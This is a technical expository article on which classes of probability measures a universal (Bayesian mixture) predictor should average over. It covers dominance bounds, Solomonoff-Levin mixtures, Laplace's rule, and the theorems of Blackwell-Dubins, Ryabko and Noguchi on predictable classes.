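# Which measures a universal predictor should mix over, and what theorems restrict the choice

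## Predicting with a mixture, and the question of what goes into it

Sequence prediction is the task of forecasting the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. The symbols might represent wet and dry days, or the digits of a number. A forecaster who has seen 1101 states a probability that the next symbol is a 1, sees the actual symbol, and then uses the longer history to predict the one after it. An alphabet of two symbols is enough for most of the theory. Many problems that look different can be framed as sequence prediction. Learning to classify pictures, for example, amounts to predicting every second entry of a sequence in which pictures alternate with their labels.

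A universal predictor is a rule for forecasting a sequence of data without knowing what kind of process produces it. The usual construction starts from a collection of candidate processes, gives each a starting weight, averages their forecasts, and moves weight towards the candidates that have forecast well. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964, and its candidates include every process that a computer program can describe. Such averages have strong guarantees, but only for processes in the collection, so the choice of collection matters. Several theorems limit this choice, but it is less settled whether together they leave only one sensible answer.

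### Measures and semimeasures

A *measure* here is a probability distribution over infinite sequences. It is specified by giving, for each finite string $x$, the probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$. The empty string must have probability 1, and each string's probability must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-symbol extensions, so $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$. For example, independent flips of a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4 define a measure that gives the string 110 probability 3/4 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 9/64. Another measure puts all its probability on the single sequence 010101…. After the history $x$, the predicted probability of a 1 is $\mu(1|x)=\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$.

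A *semimeasure* $\mu$ needs only to satisfy $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)\le\mu(x)$ and assign at most 1 to the empty string. An example is a device that prints a 1 with probability 0.5, prints a 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise stops printing for good. Semimeasures matter because computer programs can also stop printing, either by halting or by running for ever without printing another symbol. *Normalisation* rescales the forecasts so that they sum to one, which turns the device's 0.5 and 0.4 into 5/9 and 4/9.

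*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) distinguishes several levels of difficulty in computing a measure's values, and most of the later results use three of them. A measure is *computable* if some program returns each value to any requested accuracy and then halts. The 3/4 coin is computable, and so is a coin with bias 1/π. A list of measures is a *uniformly computable family* if one program can do this for every measure on the list, given only the measure's place in it. The coins whose bias is a fraction form such a family.

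The other two levels need a number that no program can compute. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $c$ be the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every $n$ whose program eventually halts. Anyone can run all the programs side by side and add $2^{-n}$ whenever program $n$ halts. The running total climbs towards $c$ and never overshoots, but nobody can tell how much climbing remains, since a program that is still running may yet halt. (Computing $c$ to any accuracy would let one decide which programs halt, and Turing showed that no program can do that.)

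A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce such rising lower bounds for its values. For example, a device that prints a 1 with probability $c$ at each step, and otherwise prints nothing more, gives a string of $k$ ones the probability $c^k$. This defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Suppose instead that a coin lands 1 with probability $c$ and 0 with probability $1-c$. The estimates of $1-c$ fall as those of $c$ rise, so the estimate of $c(1-c)$, the probability of the string 10, can rise and then fall. These estimates all converge, but we can't tell how close they are to the true values, so the coin's distribution is only *limit-computable*.

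Only a semimeasure can be at the middle level, lower semicomputable without being computable, which is why semimeasures keep returning even though they look like a technical nuisance. Hutter explains that the probabilities a true measure gives to all strings of a given length sum to one, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on any one of them. A program can then compute each probability by tightening both bounds until they are close enough.

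### A mixture worked by hand

A *class* is the set of measures or semimeasures that someone has chosen to average over. Given a countable class $\mathcal M$ and a positive weight $w_\nu$ for each member $\nu$, with weights summing to at most one, the *mixture* is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

Suppose the class contains three coins, which land 1 with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and each starts with weight 1/3. The data are 1101. A coin that lands 1 with probability θ gives this string probability θ³(1−θ). Bayes's rule multiplies each coin's weight by the probability it gives the string, then rescales the products to sum to one.

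| Coin's probability of a 1 | Probability of 1101 | Weight after 1101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/256 | 3/46 |
| 1/2 | 16/256 | 16/46 |
| 3/4 | 27/256 | 27/46 |

The forecast for the next symbol averages the three biases with the new weights, which gives 3/46 · 1/4 + 16/46 · 1/2 + 27/46 · 3/4 = 29/46, or about 0.63, up from 0.5 before any data. Dividing $\xi(11011)$ by $\xi(1101)$ gives the same 29/46, so the reweighting is already in the definition of $\xi$ and we never have to do it explicitly.

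Nothing in the example singles out three coins, and it is natural to want all of them. Bayes and Laplace used every bias θ between 0 and 1, spread evenly, which replaces the sum by an integral. For a string with $k$ ones among $n$ symbols,

$$\xi(x)=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

and dividing the value for $x1$ by the value for $x$ leaves $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1101 it gives 4/6, a little bolder than the three-coin mixture, which cannot go above 3/4 whatever the data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, retells Laplace's own application. Laplace took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, and so put the probability that it would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

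### The guarantee, and the line that needs membership

All the terms in the sum that defines $\xi$ are non-negative, so dropping all but one of them can only lower the total. For every string $x$ and every member $\nu$ of the class,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

This property, called *dominance*, means that the mixture gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives it. For the string 1101 and the 3/4 coin, the inequality is 46/768 ≥ 27/768. A predictor that dominates every member of a class is *universal* for that class.

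Suppose now that a measure $\mu$ generates the data. The standard score for a forecaster who does not know $\mu$ is the *log loss*, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true and the predicted probability of the data:

$$D_n=\mathbf E\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_t|x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t|x_{<t})}.$$

Here $\mathbf E$ is the average over data drawn from $\mu$, $x_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ symbols, and $x_{<t}$ is the symbols before the $t$-th. The second equality holds because the probability of a string is the product of its step-by-step forecasts, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each term of the sum is at least zero because no forecaster beats the true probabilities on average.

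If $\mu$ is in the class, dominance applies to $\mu$ itself. Rearranged, it gives $\mu(x)/\xi(x)\le 1/w_\mu$ for every string. Take logarithms, average, and the result is

$$D_n\le\ln\frac1{w_\mu}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound also holds for the total over infinitely many steps. When one of its three coins generates the data, the three-coin mixture has a total expected loss of at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The expected loss at each step cannot be negative, so at most 109 steps can have an expected loss above 0.01, and the mixture's forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

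Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, lists several other ways to measure the gap between the two forecasts at each step, including the squared Euclidean distance, whose expected sum has the same upper bound. For another of these measures, the squared Hellinger distance, Hutter shows that the running total exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ by $c$ or more with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. There is also a bound for decisions based on the mixture. If each step carries a loss between 0 and 1, the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of an informed forecaster's by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)}$. For example, someone who knows that a coin has bias 3/4 and guesses 1 every time expects 250 errors in 1,000 tosses, compared with fewer than 300 for someone who guesses from the three-coin mixture.

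The proof uses the assumption that $\mu$ is in the class only once, when it applies dominance to $\mu$. That step keeps the term $w_\mu\mu(x)$ and drops the rest of the sum, so it needs $\mu$ to be in the class. The other steps hold for any two measures. If the real coin has bias 9/10, the three-coin sum contains no such term, the ratio $\mu/\xi$ is unbounded, and the proof fails.

The proof requires only dominance, which is slightly weaker than membership. For example, suppose a process picks the 1/4 coin or the 3/4 coin by a fair flip and then tosses the chosen coin forever. This process is not one of the three members, but the mixture gives every string at least 2/3 of the probability that the process gives it, so the bound holds with 2/3 in place of the weight.

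The inequality can also be read without assuming a true process. On every string, the mixture's logarithmic score is worse than that of any member $\nu$ by at most $\ln(1/w_\nu)$. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes the two ideals that these readings suggest. A *universally reliable* method does almost as well as someone who knows the mechanism behind the data, whatever the mechanism is. A *universally optimal* method does almost as well as any other prediction method, whatever the data are. Both ideals require someone to specify the class, which is a set of guesses about the world under the first and a set of competing predictors under the second.

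The argument must be modified for Laplace's mixture, because an even spread gives no single coin positive weight. Hutter describes the standard fix, which keeps a small neighbourhood of the true bias instead of a single term. The neighbourhood has to shrink as data accumulate, so the upper bound grows like half the logarithm of $n$. For a coin with bias 3/4, the bound is roughly 3.4 nats after a thousand tosses and 6.8 after a million. It grows because the mixture includes every coin, but slowly enough that the forecasts still converge.

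### The class and the weights

A mixture requires two choices that are easy to confuse, the class of hypotheses and their weights. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis with weight zero contributes nothing and might as well be left out of the class. So the class consists of the hypotheses with positive weight, and the remaining choice is how much weight each one gets.

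Laplace's rule shows that the difference matters. Suppose every raven so far has been black, and write 1 for black. The even spread over biases gives $n$ ones in a row the probability $1/(n+1)$. After $n$ black ravens, the next $k$ will all be black with probability $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The hypothesis that all ravens are black therefore keeps probability zero after any number of black ravens. Hutter fixes this by giving half the total weight to the coin that always lands 1, which was already in the mixture but only as a point on a continuum, with no weight of its own. After $n$ black ravens, the universal hypothesis then has probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the chance that the next raven is not black drops from $1/(n+2)$ to $1/(n+2)^2$.

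Once a countable class is fixed, the question of how to weight its measures has a fairly complete answer. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. With weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the loss is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, and Hutter argues that no other weighting that a short program can compute, or even just approximate from below, improves this bound by more than a constant. People dispute the constant, which depends on the programming language. The question of which class to use has no comparable answer. The restrictions examined below apply to the class, and weights come in only where a result depends on them.

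### Why not include everything?

The bound alone favors a large class, because it grows slowly with the number of members. With $N$ members of equal weight, the bound is $\ln N$, so going from three candidates to a million raises it from 1.1 nats to 13.8, in total over all predictions. An infinite class cannot have equal weights, but it can give its $m$-th member weight $1/(m(m+1))$. These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to one, and the bound for the $m$-th member is about $2\ln m$. The guarantee requires the true process to be in the class, and this assumption is weaker when the class is larger.

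A second reason to choose a large class is that a strict Bayesian must fix the class before seeing the data. Hutter (2009) points this out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* and notes that scientists seldom work that way. Astronomers knew about the drift of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, which explains it. A physicist whose class lacked general relativity could not have added it later by Bayes's rule, which only moves weight among existing members. A class large enough to include the theory from the start avoids this problem.

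Rathmanner and Hutter nonetheless recommend the smallest class that contains the true process, since every unnecessary member takes weight from the relevant ones and loosens the bound in the short run. This is sound advice for someone who already knows a lot about that process. For induction in general, they concede that the class has to be very large, because essentially no conceivable hypothesis can be disregarded.

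A mixture cannot give positive weight to every measure. At most $n$ measures can have weight $1/n$ or more, so only countably many can have positive weight, and the coins alone are uncountable. Laplace's integral still mixes over all the coins, which suggests that counting is not the real limit, but leaves open which larger classes can be handled in a similar way. Even for a countable class, there may be no program that computes the mixture, or only hopelessly slow ones. And when the forecaster is part of what has to be forecast, as in a game between two players who model each other, a class can fail to contain the predictor built from it.

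### How the question arose

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) presents several models of induction. One assigns each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) print it. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented", and the convergence theorem did not appear until 1978. According to Hutter, Solomonoff also defined and studied the mixture over all computable measures.

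No program can list exactly the computable measures, because no program can decide in general whether another program computes a measure. The mixture therefore can't be built by going through such a list and adding the terms. Leonid Levin solved this by enlarging the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include all the computable measures and which a program can list, with repetitions. The extension dates from Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, which also set out Kolmogorov's theory of complexity. The mixture over this larger class is the *Solomonoff-Levin mixture*, written $M$. Up to a constant factor, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints something that begins with $x$. $M$ is lower semicomputable, though not computable, so it belongs to the class it averages over. Normalising it preserves its dominance,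 but the result is no longer lower semicomputable, only limit-computable.

Levin's class is thus defined as it is partly for convenience, and Hutter asked in 2005 what is so special about it. Any countable class yields a mixture that dominates its members, so dominance does not make Levin's class special. Hutter thinks it matters for prediction whether the mixture is computable in at least one of the senses above, but not whether $M$ belongs to its own class.

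Hutter returned to the question in three entries of his 2009 list of open problems. In item 4.j he proposes studying mixtures over other classes of semimeasures as a way to approach a convergence problem that $M$ has on certain individual sequences. Items 5.b and 5.c concern AIXI, his model of an agent that chooses actions to maximise reward and uses a version of $M$ to predict their effects. In 5.b he suggests restricting the environments to narrower classes, where theorems may be easier to prove. In 5.c he replaces $M$ with a mixture over an arbitrary class and seeks relative results, in the sense that if some policy has a desirable property in that class, the mixture agent should have it too.

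The journal version of *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* ends with Hutter's rough ranking of 28 problems by importance, in which these three come 22nd, 23rd and 17th. The *grain of truth* problem, item 5.j, is first. When two AIXI agents play against each other, the assumption behind their guarantees fails for both, because AIXI is not computable and so neither agent is a computable environment for the other. Hutter asks whether any interesting class contains the agent built from it, which is also a question about what to put in the class.

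## Which classes of measures any predictor can cover

If no predictor covers a class, it does not matter whether a program can compute a mixture or whether the class contains its own predictor. We therefore start by considering all predictors, including uncomputable ones.

A predictor that gives a probability for the next symbol after every possible history also fixes the probability of every finite string, which is the product of the forecasts along it. A predictor is therefore a measure, the same kind of object as the process that generates the data. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, builds a general theory on this observation. $D_n(\mu,\rho)$ is the log loss of a predictor $\rho$ over the first $n$ symbols when $\mu$ generates them. Losses are now in bits because base-2 logarithms are more convenient here (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

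### No predictor covers every sequence

For any predictor $\rho$ for binary sequences, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. Each next symbol is the one to which $\rho$ assigns probability below 1/2 given the symbols so far, or 0 if both have probability exactly 1/2. For every $n$, the first $n$ symbols have probability at most $2^{-n}$ under $\rho$ and probability 1 under the measure that always produces this sequence, so the log loss of $\rho$ on them is at least $n$ bits.

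The bad sequence can be very simple, such as 010101… for Laplace's rule. The rule starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, so the first symbol is 0. It then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the next symbol is 1. After 01 the probability returns to 1/2, so the next symbol is 0, and after 010 it is 2/5, so the next symbol is 1.

A forecaster who says 1/2 every time loses exactly $n$ bits on every sequence. In the worst case over all sequences, then, no predictor does better than one that ignores the data. (If a program computes $\rho$, another program can print the bad sequence, which is why computable predictors face a further limit.)

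The bad sequence depends on the predictor, and for any single sequence some predictor gets every symbol right. Any countable class also has a good predictor, which is a mixture that gives every member positive weight. The hard cases are uncountable classes, and only some of them have a good predictor. No predictor does well on all binary sequences, but Laplace's rule does well on coins of every bias, which also form an uncountable class. Whether a predictor "covers" an uncountable class depends a good deal on what we require of its forecasts.

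### Predicting the whole future

Total variation is the most demanding standard in common use. After the data $x$, compare the probabilities that the two measures give to every event $A$, and take the largest difference:

$$v(\mu,\rho\,|\,x)=\sup_A\,|\mu(A|x)-\rho(A|x)|.$$

A predictor $\rho$ *predicts $\mu$ in total variation* if, with $\mu$-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\mu$ assign to any event, given the data so far, tends to zero as data accumulate. The event might be that the next symbol is a 1, or that ones make up three quarters of the sequence in the long run.

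A measure $\mu$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $\rho$ if every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\rho$. Dominance implies this, because a predictor that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its $\mu$-probability does the same for every event. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$, then $\rho$ predicts $\mu$ in total variation. Kalai and Lehrer proved the converse in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1994), so the two properties are equivalent. Absolute continuity of $\mu$ with respect to $\rho$ still allows $\rho$ to give positive probability to events that have probability zero under $\mu$. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if absolute continuity holds in both directions, two forecasters with these measures can each be certain that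 their opinions will merge.

Absolute continuity is enough because it makes the ratio $\mu(x_{1:n})/\rho(x_{1:n})$ converge, with $\mu$-probability 1, to a positive finite number as $n$ grows. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, $\mu$ and $\rho$ must assign nearly the same conditional probabilities to future events, because a larger difference would change the ratio further.

For the converse, suppose that some event $A$ has positive probability under $\mu$ and probability zero under $\rho$. Its conditional probability under $\rho$ stays at zero whatever the data. But if the actual sequence belongs to $A$, then by a theorem of Paul Lévy the conditional probability $\mu(A|x_{1:n})$ tends to 1 as the data come in. On those sequences the gap between the two measures therefore tends to 1, its maximum value. Ryabko shows that, with $\mu$-probability 1, the gap converges either to 0 or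 to 1.

### The separability theorem

A predictor for a whole class must be a single measure with respect to which every member is absolutely continuous. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) proves that a single measure can predict every member of a class in total variation if and only if the class is separable in total variation distance. The distance between two measures is their total variation before any data arrive, $v(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)|$. A class is *separable* in this distance if some countable set of its members contains members arbitrarily close to every member of the class, just as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number.

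Suppose first that the class is separable, and let $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ be a countable dense subset. Form the mixture $\nu=\sum_k w_k\nu_k$ with any positive weights that sum to one. Take a member $\mu$ and an event $A$ with $\mu(A)=\varepsilon>0$. Some $\nu_k$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\mu$, so $\nu_k(A)\ge\varepsilon/2$, and therefore

$$\nu(A)\ \ge\ w_k\,\nu_k(A)\ \ge\ w_k\,\varepsilon/2\ >\ 0.$$

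So $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does the rest.

Now suppose that some predictor $\rho$ covers the class. Each member $\mu$ is then absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$, and so has a density $f_\mu$, a function whose integral over any event, weighted by $\rho$, equals the event's $\mu$-probability. For any two members and any event,

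$$|\mu(A)-\mu'(A)|\ \le\ \int|f_\mu-f_{\mu'}|\,d\rho.$$

Members with similar densities are therefore close in total variation. Step functions with finitely many steps, rational heights, and steps that depend only on a finite beginning of the sequence can approximate any density as closely as we like, and there are countably many of them. Since these functions need not be densities of members, for each step function and each $m$ we pick one member whose density lies within $1/m$ of it, if there is one. The chosen members form a countable dense subset of the class.

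Every countable class passes the test because it is its own countable dense subset. The class of all computable measures, which Solomonoff wanted to cover, is countable. It therefore has a predictor by this strict standard, but computing that predictor is a problem.

No predictor can cover the class of all coins. Let $T_p$ be the set of sequences in which ones have limiting frequency $p$. By the law of large numbers, the coin with bias $p$ gives $T_p$ probability 1 and every other coin gives it probability 0. Any two coins are therefore at distance 1, so a subset that comes within 1/2 of every coin must contain them all and so be uncountable. More directly, a predictor for all coins would have to give every $T_p$ positive probability, but these sets do not overlap, so only countably many of them can have positive probability.

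Laplace's rule therefore fails this standard on coins. After a million tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, its forecast of heads on the next toss is very likely close to 3/4. But it still assigns probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 3/4, which has true probability 1. The gap is therefore 1 before the first toss and stays at 1 after any number of tosses.

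Suppose instead that a process first draws a bias at random from some probability density on the interval from 0 to 1, and then tosses a coin with that bias forever. Every such process is absolutely continuous with respect to Laplace's mixture, so one predictor covers them all, even though there are uncountably many. Total variation therefore allows some uncountable classes, but it rules out one of the most elementary classes in statistics because of events that no finite amount of data could confirm.

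### Requiring only a small average loss

A more lenient standard requires the average log loss to vanish, so $D_n(\mu,\rho)/n\to0$ for every member $\mu$. Only the forecast of the next symbol counts, and the forecaster may keep making mistakes if they become rare or small enough on average. The total loss can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than $n$. Laplace's rule easily meets this standard for coins, with a total loss of about half the logarithm of $n$.

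A mixture over countably many coins passes too. Since a mixture $\xi$ scores at most $\log(1/w_\nu)$ worse than its component $\nu$ on every string, data from any measure $\mu$, inside the class or outside it, satisfy

$$D_n(\mu,\xi)\ \le\ D_n(\mu,\nu)+\log\frac1{w_\nu}.$$

When the true bias is $p$, a component with bias $q$ loses

$$h(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

bits per toss, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a fraction $q$ close to $p$. Dividing the bound by $n$ makes the price of the weight disappear in the long run, so the average loss of the mixture tends to zero.

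For example, suppose the true bias is 1/π, about 0.3183, which is irrational. Each fraction $a/b$ in lowest terms gets the weight $1/(b^2(b+1))$, and these weights sum to less than one. The table shows the bound, in bits, that each of three components gives on the mixture's total loss.

| Component | Price of its weight | Bound after 10 tosses | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
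| 1/2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 101 | 97,500 |
| 1/3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 744 |
| 7/22 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |

All three bounds hold at once, so the smallest number in each column is the tightest bound. As the data grow, the tightest bound comes from a more accurate fraction with a smaller weight. The mixture contains all the fractions from the start, so there is no need to switch between them.

The same method extends from coins to all *stationary* processes, those in which a given pattern is as likely to start at one position as at any other. A process has *memory $k$* if the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. For binary data, one probability for each of the $2^k$ possible blocks describes how such a process continues. If these probabilities are rational, there are only countably many such processes across all $k$. Ryabko shows that a mixture over this countable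 collection has vanishing average loss on every stationary process.

Many stationary processes have no finite memory. For example, a machine might switch at random between two hidden settings, with a noisy symbol as the only sign of the current one. Every past symbol carries some information about the setting, but very old symbols carry little, and the proof uses this fact. Let $h_k$ be the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol for someone who knows the process but sees only the last $k$ symbols. As $k$ grows, $h_k$ never rises, and it converges to $h_\infty$, the uncertainty that remains given the entire past. The best component with memory $k$ therefore loses about $h_k-h_\infty$ bits per symbol in the long run, and rounding its probabilities to fractions adds as little as we like. The mixture's long-run average loss is at most $h_k-h_\infty$ for every $k$, so it must be zero.

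In 1988, Boris Ryabko built the first predictor for all stationary processes by mixing predictors for each memory length. This result is much weaker than the one for coins. The same work showed that no rate of convergence holds for all stationary processes at once, and that no predictor's forecasts converge to the truth on every such process unless we average the errors over time.

### A mixture is always good enough

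Coins and stationary processes both have a predictor that is a mixture of countably many members. In Ryabko (2009), in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*, this becomes a general theorem: if any predictor at all has vanishing average loss on every member of a class, then so does some countable mixture over the class. The 2020 book contains a stronger version that also applies when no predictor's loss vanishes. For every class and every predictor $\rho$, there is a mixture $\nu$ of countably many members such that

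$$D_n(\mu,\nu)\ \le\ D_n(\mu,\rho)+8\log n+O(\log\log n)$$

for every member $\mu$ and every $n$. The class can be any set of measures whatever. After a million symbols the leading term is about 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol.

One of Ryabko's examples is the class of all individual sequences in which ones have limiting frequency 1/3, each treated as a measure that produces that sequence with certainty. A coin with bias 1/3 loses about 0.918 bits per symbol on each of them, and no predictor has a better worst case. By the theorem, some mixture over the class does as well as the coin, apart from the logarithmic term. This looks almost paradoxical, because every component of the mixture is deterministic and one wrong symbol eliminates it.

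A mixture of members of the class can match the coin if it includes enough of them. There are roughly $2^{0.918n}$ strings of length $n$ in which about a third of the symbols are ones. For each string, we choose one member of the class that begins with it, and we give all the chosen members equal weight. Once the frequency of ones in the true sequence has settled near 1/3, one of the chosen members agrees with its first $n$ symbols. That member has weight about $2^{-0.918n}$, so the mixture loses about $0.918n$ bits, the same as the coin. To get a single mixture that works for all lengths, we combine the mixtures for every $n$, with weights that decrease slowly as $n$ grows.

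The general proof does the same bookkeeping for members that are partly random. Fix a length $n$ and, for simplicity, binary symbols. For each member $\mu$, set aside the strings to which $\mu$ gives less than $1/n$ of their probability under $\rho$. These strings have total $\mu$-probability below $1/n$. Sort the others into $k$ bands by the size of the ratio $\mu(x)/\rho(x)$, so that in band $i$ the ratio is at most about $2^{in/k}$ and, apart from a factor $n$, at least $2^{(i-1)n/k}$. (Averaging $\rho$ with a fair coin beforehand, which costs at most one bit, stops the ratio from going much above $2^n$.)

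We then choose members for each band greedily. The first is the member whose strings in the band have the largest total probability under $\rho$, and each later one adds the most $\rho$-probability not yet covered. These additions do not overlap and never increase in probability, so after $l$ choices no member can have uncovered strings in the band with total $\rho$-probability above $1/l$. Their $\mu$-probability is then at most about $2^{in/k}/l$, which is too small to matter when $l$ equals $kn$ times $2^{in/k}$.

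This means that band $i$ requires about $2^{in/k}$ members, so each can have a weight of about $2^{-in/k}$, up to factors that are powers of $n$ and $k$. But on the strings it covers, each chosen member gives at least about $2^{(i-1)n/k}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives. The small weight and the large ratio nearly cancel. What remains is

$$\nu(x)\ \ge\ \frac{2^{-n/k}}{n^5k^3\cdot(\text{constants and logarithms})}\;\rho(x)$$

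on every covered string. Ryabko takes $k$ to be about $n/\log\log n$. The factor $2^{-n/k}$ then costs only $\log\log n$ bits, and $n^5k^3$ is less than $n^8$, which costs at most $8\log n$ bits. A further small component keeps the loss on uncovered strings to about $n$ bits. Since those strings have total probability of at most $2/n$, they add only a constant to the expected loss. The bound already includes the price of combining the mixtures for all lengths.

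The weights in this construction must decrease slowly, whereas any positive weights work for prediction in total variation. Suppose that component $k$ produces $k$ zeros and then ones forever, and that the actual data are all zeros. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the mixture loses about 10.7 bits over the first 1,000 zeros, and its average loss per symbol tends to zero. With weights $2^{-k}$, it loses 999 bits, only one fewer than if it had given each symbol probability 1/2. So when the data come from outside the list of components, whether the average loss tends to zero can depend on the weights.

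Ryabko shows that the extra term in the theorem cannot be a constant, using the class of all sequences that contain only finitely many ones. Let $\rho$ be a fair coin, which loses exactly $n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols of any sequence. For any mixture over the class, let $r_n$ be the total weight of the components that have a 1 at position $n$ or later. Every sequence in the class has a last 1, if it has any, so $r_n$ tends to zero. Only the components counted in $r_n$ can begin with one of the $2^{n-1}$ strings of length $n$ that end in a 1, so at least one of these strings has probability at most $r_n/2^{n-1}$ under the mixture. On a member of the class that begins with this string, the mixture loses at least $n-1+\log(1/r_n)$ bits. This exceeds the coin's loss by at least $\log(1/r_n)-1$, which grows without limit.

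The growth can be arbitrarily slow, which leaves a wide gap between this lower bound and $8\log n$. The comparison also favors the coin. If every member has positive weight, the mixture's loss on any fixed member eventually stops growing, while the coin keeps losing one bit per symbol. The mixture does worse than the coin only on members that change with $n$.

Anyone who trusts the chosen class to contain the true process has no reason, given the theorem, to look for a predictor other than a mixture over that class. If the true process lies outside the class, a mixture can do much worse than some other predictor. The theorem gives no guidance on which class to choose, because it applies equally to all of them. For the class of all sequences, the promised mixture is about as good as blind guessing. The theorem also doesn't provide an algorithm, because its proof relies on starting with a predictor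 that already does well and, for every length, searching the entire class for the best member to add next.

### When the average loss can vanish

In 2020 Ryabko knew of no non-trivial condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a class to have a predictor with vanishing average log loss, and none seems to have appeared since. Such a condition would be a useful test, like separability in total variation. There are several sufficient conditions.

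One of them is again separability, measured by long-run average log loss instead of total variation distance. If countably many members come arbitrarily close to every member in this sense, then any mixture of them with positive weights works, by the same argument as for the rational coins. But a class can have a good predictor without being separable in this sense. Take all sequences with fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros among the first $n$ symbols, for every $n$. Each sequence, treated as a measure, gives every other sequence probability zero, so its log loss on them is infinite and no countable subset comes close to all of them. Yet a predictor that gives a 0 probability $1/(n+1)$ at step $n$ has a total loss below $(\sqrt n+1)\log(n+1)$ bits on every sequence in the class, which is at most 0.02 bits per symbol after a million symbols.

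Another approach measures how varied the members are over the first $n$ symbols. Each string of length $n$ has a highest probability that any member gives it, and $c_n$ is the sum of these maxima over all such strings. For coins and $n=2$, the strings 00 and 11 each have a maximum of 1, from coins that always land the same way, and 01 and 10 each have a maximum of 1/4, so $c_2=2.5$. In general $c_n\le n+1$ for coins, since the strings with a given number of ones together contribute at most 1. Dividing the maxima by $c_n$ gives a probability distribution over strings of length $n$, and a mixture of these distributions over all $n$ has a loss of at most $\log c_n+O(\log n)$. So a predictor exists whenever $\log c_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The condition fails for the class of all sequences, where $c_n=2^n$ and no predictor exists. It also fails for stationary processes, where $c_n$ is at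 least $2^n/n$, although they do have a predictor.

A sharper condition uses the *channel capacity* of the class, a quantity from communication theory. Suppose a member of the class is drawn at random from a finite list. The first $n$ symbols give, on average, some number of bits of information about which member was drawn. The capacity at length $n$ is the least upper bound of this number over all lists and all ways of drawing from them. It equals the lowest worst-case loss over $n$ symbols that predictors can achieve or approach. Ryabko combines near-optimal predictors for each length into one whose loss exceeds the capacity by $O(\log n)$, so the average loss per symbol tends to zero if the capacity grows more slowly than $n$. The capacity grows like $\log n$ for coins but in proportion to $n$ for stationary processes, so this condition doesn't cover stationary processes either.

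No condition that depends only on the first $n$ symbols, for each $n$ separately, can be necessary and sufficient for a class to be predictable. The sequences with finitely many ones form a countable class, which is easy to predict. But their first $n$ symbols can be any binary string of length $n$, just as in the class of all sequences, which nobody can predict.

Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, gives a complete answer for a closely related standard, which requires forecasts of the next symbol to converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The motivation comes from economics, where players in a repeated game who care less and less about later payoffs don't need forecasts about the infinite future. Noguchi also treats a looser standard, which requires accurate forecasts only at a fraction of steps that tends to one. Lehrer and Smorodinsky introduced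 this looser standard in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) and gave many cases that satisfy it without absolute continuity.

Noguchi's condition uses *conditioning rules*, which sort all possible histories into finitely many groups. A rule describes a process to within $\varepsilon$ if the probabilities of the next symbol differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two histories in the same group. The rule that puts all histories in one group describes every coin exactly, and sorting histories by their last $k$ symbols does the same for every process with memory $k$. A class has a predictor whose forecasts converge if and only if some countable list of rules contains, for every member and every $\varepsilon > 0$, a rule that describes the member to within $\varepsilon$ from some time on, with probability 1. The condition for the looser standard is the same, with "at almost all times"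 in place of "from some time on".

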